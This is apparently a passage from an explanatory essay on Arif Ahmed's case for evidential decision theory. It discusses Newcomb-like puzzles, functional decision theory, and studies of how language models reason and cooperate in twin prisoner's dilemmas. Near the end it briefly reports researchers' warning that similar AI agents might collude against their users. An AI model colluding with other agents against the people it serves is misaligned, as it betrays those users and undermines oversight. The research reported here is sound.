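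Adam Elga has since strengthened the argument. According to Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Elga offers a formal proof that no way of supposing an act can both give the right answer about the laws and recommend two-boxing in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on those laws. Fusco defends CDT by treating the laws as a kind of predictor. That there are so many incompatible repairs suggests to me that Ahmed has found a real fault in the usual statement of CDT, but a fault in how causalists handle determinism isn't necessarily a reason to take one box.

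In *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) argue that CDT also conflicts with quantum statistics on three of eight hypotheses about entangled particles. In the book's version, two causally isolated detectors on different settings give matching readings a quarter of the time. A bet that pays $1 for a mismatch is therefore worth $0.75, and one that pays $2 for a match is worth only $0.50, yet Ahmed argues that CDT recommends betting on a match for some choice of settings. In *Betting on collapse*, Schwarz replies that in 1964 John Bell refuted the assumptions Ahmed makes about the chances, and that a causalist who uses the ordinary quantum probabilities will make the better bet.

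### The psychopath button

In 2007 Andy Egan published a case that persuaded many philosophers to revise CDT or give it up. In it, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like that to happen, unless you are a psychopath yourself. You are confident that you aren't one, but also that only a psychopath would press the button. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, gives pressing a value of 10 if you are not a psychopath and −90 if you are, and gives doing nothing a value of 0. If you are 95 per cent sure that you are not a psychopath, CDT seems to value pressing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 and so to recommend it. But pressing gives you excellent evidence that you are about to die. Egan concludes, as most people do, that you shouldn't press.

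Ahmed might have been expected to welcome an embarrassment for CDT. In *Push the Button* (2012) he instead argues that a causalist cannot simply add Egan's verdict to the rest of her views. His argument, which he also gives in the book, compares three options:

- A: press Egan's button, which suggests that you are a psychopath.
- B: press another button that also kills all psychopaths and costs you 1, but suggests nothing about you.
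- Z: do nothing.

If you must choose between A and B, the psychopaths die either way and A is cheaper, so the reasoning that favours two-boxing also favours A. Between B and Z, everyone can agree on B, which is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 91 = 4. Between Z and A, Egan's verdict favours Z. You therefore prefer A to B, B to Z and Z to A, so whichever you choose, you would rather have chosen another.

Egan's verdict and the preference for A over B are together inconsistent with transitive preferences (if you prefer A to B and B to Z, you prefer A to Z). Ahmed keeps transitivity and concludes in the 2012 article that "CDT stands" and that a causalist should press A and reject Egan's intuition. An evidentialist can accept the intuition. She ranks B first, Z second and A last, because pressing A would be terrible news. Her preferences don't form a cycle, because she never preferred A to B. If the argument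 works, it therefore rules out a compromise theory that recommends both taking two boxes and leaving Egan's button alone.

Weirich replies that transitivity applies only while the grounds of preference stay constant, and that changing the available options may change those grounds. Schwarz explains how the grounds could change. On his view, a follower of CDT should keep revising her beliefs as she deliberates. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, describes the procedure. She calculates the expected utility of each act, becomes more confident that she will perform the best one, and updates her beliefs about the world to match. She repeats this until nothing changes.

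When you apply the procedure to A and Z, your preference keeps reversing at first. Inclining towards pressing A makes you more confident that you are a psychopath, so pressing looks worse and you incline away from it, which makes it look better again. You settle when you are 10 per cent inclined to press and 10 per cent confident that you are a psychopath, because pressing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as doing nothing. When the choice is between A and B, you become confident that you will press A and that you are a psychopath, and A is worth about −90. Because A's value depends on the alternatives, the cycle doesn't show that anyone has ranked the same three options inconsistently.

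This seems to me a good answer to the charge of intransitivity, but the resting state is strange. Ahmed asks how you could be 90 per cent confident that you will do one thing while being exactly indifferent between that and the alternative, and whether this would mean you had given up your agency. Schwarz draws a comparison with a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay, which can settle on one without preferring it. Unlike the donkey, though, which can stick to its decision, someone who settles on pressing the button has an immediate reason to change her mind. Schwarz allows for this by suggesting that some process below conscious reasoning makes the final choice.

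### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's next example tests that suggestion. It builds on Death in Damascus, a story Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. Death tells you he has an appointment with you tomorrow, in either Aleppo or Damascus. He has already written down the city, based on a very reliable prediction of where you will be, and you will survive only if you are in the other one. In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed adds a merchant who will, for a small fee, toss a coin to decide where you go. Death can predict whether you will accept the offer but not how the coin will land.

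Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee d. If your credence that Death will be in Aleppo is q, CDT values the options as follows:

- Going to Aleppo: 10 × (1 − q)
- Staying in Damascus: 10 × q
- Tossing the coin: 5 − d

The values CDT assigns to going to the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The coin is worth only 5 minus the fee, so CDT never ranks it first, however small the fee. EDT values either city at about 0, because choosing it is nearly conclusive evidence that Death is waiting there. It therefore recommends paying up to half the value of your life for the coin. Ahmed thinks it obvious that you should pay a small fee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed functional decision theory (FDT), later used the case too.

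Solomon argues that a cautious version of CDT can handle some similar puzzles, in which one option is safe, but accepts that caution can't account for Ahmed's case. If you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, caution gives you no reason to pay for the coin, because going straight to Aleppo carries the same risk and saves the fee. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT more directly, arguing that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict every human choice but not a coin, and that the intuition in favour of the coin fades once we have that explanation.

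In Ahmed's 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Joyce defends CDT by appealing to deliberation. Gallow's review of the collection illustrates the defence with two vials, one of which contains poison. A predictor who is right 60 per cent of the time put the poison in the vial she expected you to choose, and you can pay a little to let an unpredictable coin choose for you. Joyce says you should deliberate until you are equally likely to choose either vial and certain not to pay for the coin. The vials are then tied, and you "pick" one by a process that isn't sensitive to reasons. Joyce grants that CDT would recommend the coin if your only alternative were to leave the picking to your future self. He thinks people want to pay because they confuse that choice with the one they face.

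Gallow, who calls himself a "lapsed causal decision theorist", can't see why the two choices should be treated differently, and neither can I. In both, you have yet to pick a vial when you finish reasoning, and picking leads to the poison 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the coin. If it is worth paying to stop your future self from picking a vial, it should also be worth paying to stop yourself from picking one a moment from now.

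In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz points out that whatever breaks the tie in your head works like a second coin, and that much depends on whether Death can predict it. He compares the average results in four cases:

| What Death can predict | Followers of CDT | Followers of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
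| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, followers of CDT do better in the first two cases, but the comparison seems to favour them unfairly. If a follower of EDT could also choose to stay undecided, and Death couldn't predict the result, she would have every reason to do so and would also average 5.

Ahmed's story is the third case, and it is still a problem for CDT. Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision here, because if you stay undecided you can be sure that Death will find you, and any of the three options looks better than that. But if you are sure that you will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better by the amount of the fee, and if you settle on Aleppo, Damascus looks better. No decision or state of indecision is stable, so CDT permits nothing. Schwarz finds this "a little awkward". He suggests that a further rule might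 rank the unstable states, with deciding to toss the coin ranked first. That is Ahmed's verdict, but CDT reaches it only with a rule that nobody would have added without the example.

### Choosing in stages

Ahmed also argues that the causalist's favourite argument counts against CDT itself. Two-boxers say that someone who takes one box could have had $1,000 more. Ahmed takes this to rest on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it will leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. He argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences of choices, where CDT violates it.

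His example is Newcomb-Insurance. At the first stage the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing if it foresaw two-boxing. At the second stage, before opening the opaque box, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25. The four possible plans pay:

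| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose you trust the predictor and expect to take both boxes. You will bet that the prediction was right, since that bet is favourable whenever the predictor is more than 75 per cent reliable. Knowing this, you compare $25 from taking both boxes with a probable loss of $75 from taking one, and CDT permits you to take both. You end up with $25 for certain, although you would have had $75 for certain if you had taken one box and bet that the prediction was wrong.

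Weirich replies that you directly control only the choice in front of you. You control a sequence indirectly, through the choices that make it up, so a sequence is rational if each of its choices is. This distinction is principled, and it fits the example, because the $75 plan requires you to bet against a predictor you trust. But the causalist must still admit that what she "could have had" matters within a single choice and not across two.

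The same reply covers a similar problem, Psycho-Insurance. Pressing a button costs you $1 if the predictor foresaw it and earns you $1 if not. You may then bet that the prediction was accurate, to win $0.50 or lose $1.50. If you press and then bet, you lose $0.50 for certain, though doing nothing would have cost you nothing. Schwarz answers that a follower of CDT need never do this. If she settles on not pressing, she can be confident that the predictor foresaw it, bet that the prediction was accurate and expect to gain $0.50. This decision is stable and better than the other stable outcomes, so Schwarz thinks CDT should require it. By my reckoning, his rule also helps in Newcomb-Insurance, where someone who expects to take one box and bet "right" will want to go on doing so, and will usually make $125. A more permissive version of CDT, which allows any stable decision, is still open to these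 objections.

EDT also does badly in some sequences of choices. In Wells's example, Eva paid to avoid looking at a light. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes another case with choices at different times, in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT.

### Discounting the future

Ahmed also discusses consistency over time in his work on whether it is rational to care less about your future the further off it is. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it can be. He thought your special reason to care about your future self depends partly on the number of psychological connections between you, such as memories and character traits, which become fewer with time. In *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018), Ahmed replies that this argument would justify a pattern of preferences that other people could exploit.

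Ahmed gives the example of someone who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, which leaves her with 40 and 90. By Tuesday, with Wednesday only a day away, she has become less patient and values a unit on Thursday at only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday. She now gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday and ends up with 50 and 50. She made both trades willingly, but she is worse off on both days than if she had made neither. Ahmed adds that she would accept both trades even if she could see them coming.

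To be safe from such trades, an agent who is equally patient at all times must discount a delay of a given length by the same factor whenever it begins. Parfit's reasoning doesn't produce a constant factor, because some connections last longer than others. Suppose that half of your present connections are permanent and that the rest halve in number every day. After one day you keep 75 per cent of them, and after two days 62.5 per cent. If you discount in proportion, the first day's delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.75 and the second day's by about 0.83. Economists call one common pattern of this kind hyperbolic discounting and use it to explain why people resolve to save or diet and then give in when tempted. Ahmed discussed that problem in *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018), a chapter in a collection edited by José Luis Bermúdez.

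Ahmed says only that the exploitation gives us a reason to call such preferences irrational, and that they are certainly inefficient. Callender (2018), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, rejects even the presumption against them. He builds what he considers the best case for discounting at a constant rate, which includes a dominance argument, and finds it deeply flawed. He concludes that discounting at a changing rate is often rational. A causalist who agrees with Callender might ask why a foreseeable loss over two choices should count so heavily against her in Newcomb-Insurance.

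## What does his work mean for AI agents, and what have alignment researchers made of it?

Ahmed calls the standard Newcomb's problem science fiction, but he accepts that a close relative of it could arise in real life. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Now suppose the other player is your psychological twin, who reasons exactly as you do but sits in another room. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give you these payoffs:

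| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As Lewis pointed out in 1979, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. The threshold is therefore the same. EDT recommends cooperating once the chance that your twin's choice matches yours passes 50.05 per cent, so your twin needs to be only slightly like you. CDT recommends defecting, because your choice has no effect on your twin's.

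AI agents are often so alike that one's choice is good evidence of another's, which is rarely true of two people. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that many agents already run on the same language model, and that models from different companies learn from overlapping data. Two such agents might bargain with each other on behalf of different users.

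Even exact copies may choose differently, though, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating, but each draws its choice independently. If a copy knows that this probability is 70 per cent, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the other copy's choice, and EDT recommends defecting. Suppose instead that it thinks the probability is equally likely to be 90 or 10 per cent. If it cooperates, its credence that the other copy cooperates should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent, and if it defects, only 18 per cent. EDT then recommends cooperating. As in the tickle defence, the recommendation depends on how much evidence a copy's choice provides about the other copy beyond what it already knows.

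### Ahmed's contacts with AI researchers

Ahmed and Huw Price were the local organisers of a conference at Cambridge from 13 to 19 May 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)*. They ran it with the Centre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The conference was about agents whose confidence about what they will decide affects how they decide. Speakers included Joyce and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. At least six talks dealt with issues from MIRI's research agenda, including one by Soares on how an AI should reason about what would happen if it acted differently.

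In October 2019 Ahmed received £66,000 from the Center on Long-Term Risk's CLR Fund to free him from teaching for a year, so that he could work on EDT and write another academic book about it. The fund supports work on preventing suffering on a vast scale, particularly from advanced AI. Its managers thought that a better understanding of non-causal reasoning might help competing AI systems reach more cooperative outcomes. They also wanted academic philosophers to see where causal reasoning falls short, since much of the work in this area had taken place outside universities. But they were unsure whether such philosophical research would ever be applicable to AI safety.

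The fund has also paid for research on whether AI systems could cooperate without causal contact. According to a related proposal called "evidential cooperation in large worlds", a big enough universe contains many distant agents who reason as you do, so your decision to promote their values is evidence that they will promote yours.

Ahmed himself seems to have written little about AI. The abstract and keywords of his 2021 Element don't mention it, and it is mostly other people who have applied his arguments to AI.

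### Functional decision theory and XOR blackmail

The developers of functional decision theory (FDT) use Ahmed's work against CDT and then reject the theory he defends. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, credit him with the example of the coin that Death can't predict, and doubt that even committed causalists would refuse to buy it. They add a case of their own, in which you can also climb Mount Olympus. The climb is expensive, but if you die there, you will get to talk to the gods afterwards. The payoffs are:

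| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Death predicts you perfectly, so climbing gets you 500 and going to either city gets you nothing. Yet wherever Death is, climbing gets you less than going to either city would, so every standard version of CDT rules out climbing. Causalists could answer Ahmed's coin case by arguing about indecision and tie-breaking, but they can't do that here. However, this case is more like Newcomb's problem than Ahmed's is, and a committed two-boxer may simply accept the result.

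EDT recommends climbing too, but Soares and Levinstein say that it does so for the wrong reason. In their view, CDT ignores correlations that matter to a decision, and EDT counts correlations that don't. FDT gives an act A the value

F(A) = Σ P(S | do(my procedure outputs A)) × V(A & S)

Here S is a possible state of the world, and "do" means imagining a change to the procedure's output and everything that depends on it, while leaving the rest alone. If a predictor models your procedure, the prediction depends on the procedure's output, much as two calculators must give the same answer to the same sum, but a lesion that makes people smoke doesn't depend on that output. FDT therefore recommends cooperating with a twin, taking one box and smoking.

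The main case against EDT is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015. In it, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter from her. She sends the letter only if either you have no termites and will pay her $1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. You have just received the letter, which explains all this.

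If you pay, you can be sure that you have no termites and have lost only $1,000. If you refuse, you can be sure that you have them and have lost $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. But paying does nothing about termites. Suppose that 1 per cent of houses have them, and compare 1,000 owners who would pay with 1,000 who wouldn't:

| | Owners who would pay | Owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
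| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Owners who get the letter | 990 | 10 |
| Total paid to the predictor | $990,000 | $0 |
| Average loss per owner | $10,990 | $10,000 |

The tickle defence doesn't help here. It works when an act is linked to bad news only through desires the agent already knows about. In this case the link comes from how the predictor chooses whom to write to, which ensures that nobody with termites both gets the letter and pays. Even if you knew your own desires perfectly and were nearly certain you would pay, refusing would still prove you had termites.

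Yudkowsky and Soares think much less of the smoking lesion, which they call "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon. They argue that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. The agent must therefore live among people who make decisions differently from her, without knowing it. That is a fair point, but earlier in the same paper they cite EDT's poor result in this problem as independent evidence that the theory is irrational.

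They have another example that avoids this fault. You can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse your choice, in which case you will need a $1,000 check-up. If you are almost sure you will take the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit you, so EDT recommends the $1. An evidentialist can answer that someone who expects to take the $100 has no such worry and will take it. But either expectation is self-fulfilling, and EDT gives you no reason to start with the better one.

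### Transparent boxes and updateless choice

An evidentialist could defend paying the predictor by saying that the letter has already arrived. Ahmed and Price defended Mary's losing bets by comparing only bets that people make on the same evidence. Among owners who have received the letter, all those who pay are free of termites and all those who refuse have them. The higher average loss in the table matters only to someone who hasn't yet heard from the predictor. Under EDT, that person should commit to refusing if she can.

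The same split appears in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put in the million only if she foresaw that you would take one box on seeing it. Once you can see the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000, so EDT, as Ahmed defends it, recommends both. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that before you looked, EDT would have recommended paying to commit yourself to one box. They say an evidentialist can justify the change because a commitment is evidence about the box's contents only before you look. Causalists similarly explain why they would commit to one-boxing before the prediction but take both boxes after it.

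FDT recommends taking one box even when you can see the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and you would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, the calculation is:

- One-boxing when it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Two-boxing when it is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

This looks strange, since you would be leaving behind $1,000 that you can see. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with Derek Parfit's case in which a driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue you from the desert only if you will pay her $1,000 once you reach the city. Many people think you should pay on arrival, even though you are already safe by then. EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money, so a driver who knows you follow either theory leaves you in the desert.

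In the form its authors prefer, FDT is updateless, which means that an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it observed anything. Wei Dai proposed updateless choice in 2009. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation posted by Rob Bensinger, Scott Garrabrant separates the question of whether to update on what you have seen from the question of whether to evaluate choices causally or evidentially. He separates both from a third question, whether you identify with your algorithm or with one physical body.

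An updateless evidentialist would keep Ahmed's way of valuing options but apply it to whole policies. She would refuse the predictor's demand, because a policy of paying costs $990 more on average in the table above, and she would take one transparent box. XOR blackmail is therefore an objection to combining EDT with updating, and does not show that causal reasoning is better. Garrabrant calls EDT "obviously philosophically correct", though he thinks CDT's structure may work better given the flawed beliefs that real agents have. Abram Demski, also of MIRI, raises the difficulty that it isn't clear how much of its knowledge an updateless agent should ignore, or whether real agents have a suitable starting point at all.

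Ahmed could adopt the updateless approach, but he would have to give up his defence of Mary, because that defence depends on using all the evidence you have when you choose.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks this drawback is too serious to accept. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In his example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies, "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." FDT does allow for the blackmailer's mistakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the demand is for $1,000 and the threatened loss is $1,000,000, so you should refuse only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a thousand, though a refuser who is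 targeted still loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

Schwarz also doubts that followers of FDT always do better. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and whose father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends that he have them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent itself behaves in the problem at hand. They could say this problem isn't fair, but they admit they have no precise definition of fairness.

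Ahmed's most serious objection to FDT is that it requires you to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it doesn't give. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, and nobody has a good alternative theory of what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is a major open problem. EDT needs only an agent's conditional credences, so Ahmed's argument from simplicity is stronger against FDT than it was against CDT.

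Schwarz suggests that anyone building an AI agent could also solve the problem by changing what the agent wants. Twins who care about each other's payoffs as much as their own have no reason to defect, whichever theory they follow.

### Taking money from predictable agents

Ahmed promised schemes for extracting money from people who think causation matters to choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer provide one that a seller could profit from. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

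Whichever box you buy, there is a 25 per cent chance that it contains the $3, so you lose 25 cents on average and EDT recommends buying neither. CDT uses the credences you have before you choose. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be your credences that she predicted you would buy the first box, the second box and neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. CDT values buying that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, so it recommends buying one.

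The seller can also make the loss certain by offering on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A follower of CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money.

The seller needs only to predict better than chance, which answers a causalist who might object that nobody can predict him so well. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3 and still make about 5 cents a sale on average. If he tosses a coin to decide, a seller who can detect this can leave both boxes empty. An AI agent would find it especially hard to be unpredictable. If it is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can run it and see what it does.

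Oesterheld and Conitzer call the example "devastating" for orthodox CDT. It is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, because the buyer can walk away at no cost and the seller has a reason to set it up. But it doesn't favour EDT over every rival, since FDT also recommends buying neither box, and XOR blackmail can take money from followers of EDT. Someone who knew an agent's source code could therefore exploit it whether it followed CDT or EDT.

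### What language models say and do

Researchers can now ask AI systems about Newcomb-like problems using DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions that is mostly the work of Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have correct answers, and random guessing scores 40 per cent on them. The other 130 are about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

In December 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to favour one-boxing. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post that recounts this result, extends the tests to models from early 2026 and finds that they take one box but would smoke in the smoking lesion problem. This combination fits both FDT and Ahmed's EDT with the tickle defence. When asked directly, at least some models prefer FDT. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after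 RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it 100 times out of 100.

A model's answers to questions about decision theory may not match its choices in a game. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent. They sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but less above that, and not at all at 100 per cent.

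The models' written reasoning often resembled EDT. It mostly focused on the model's own payoff, and it included the argument that a similar player would choose the same way more often when the score was higher. But the researchers also told five of the models that the score came from a particular test, which in some cases only compared random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score is no evidence of what the other player will do, so under EDT it gives no reason to cooperate. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B largely ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Some of the cooperation therefore seems to be a response to the word "similarity" rather than to evidence. Cooperation between AI agents is also not always welcome. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users.

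The note on Kimi reports that training a model to act in a certain way also changed what it said. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If they chose differently, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15, or about −0.07, and each defector averages (8 × 2) / 15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

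After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The scoring method helps explain the change because, like CDT, it compares each choice with alternatives while holding the other players' choices fixed. Developers are unlikely to train models on twin dilemmas this direct, and the note's authors expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and less consistent in more general multi-agent training.
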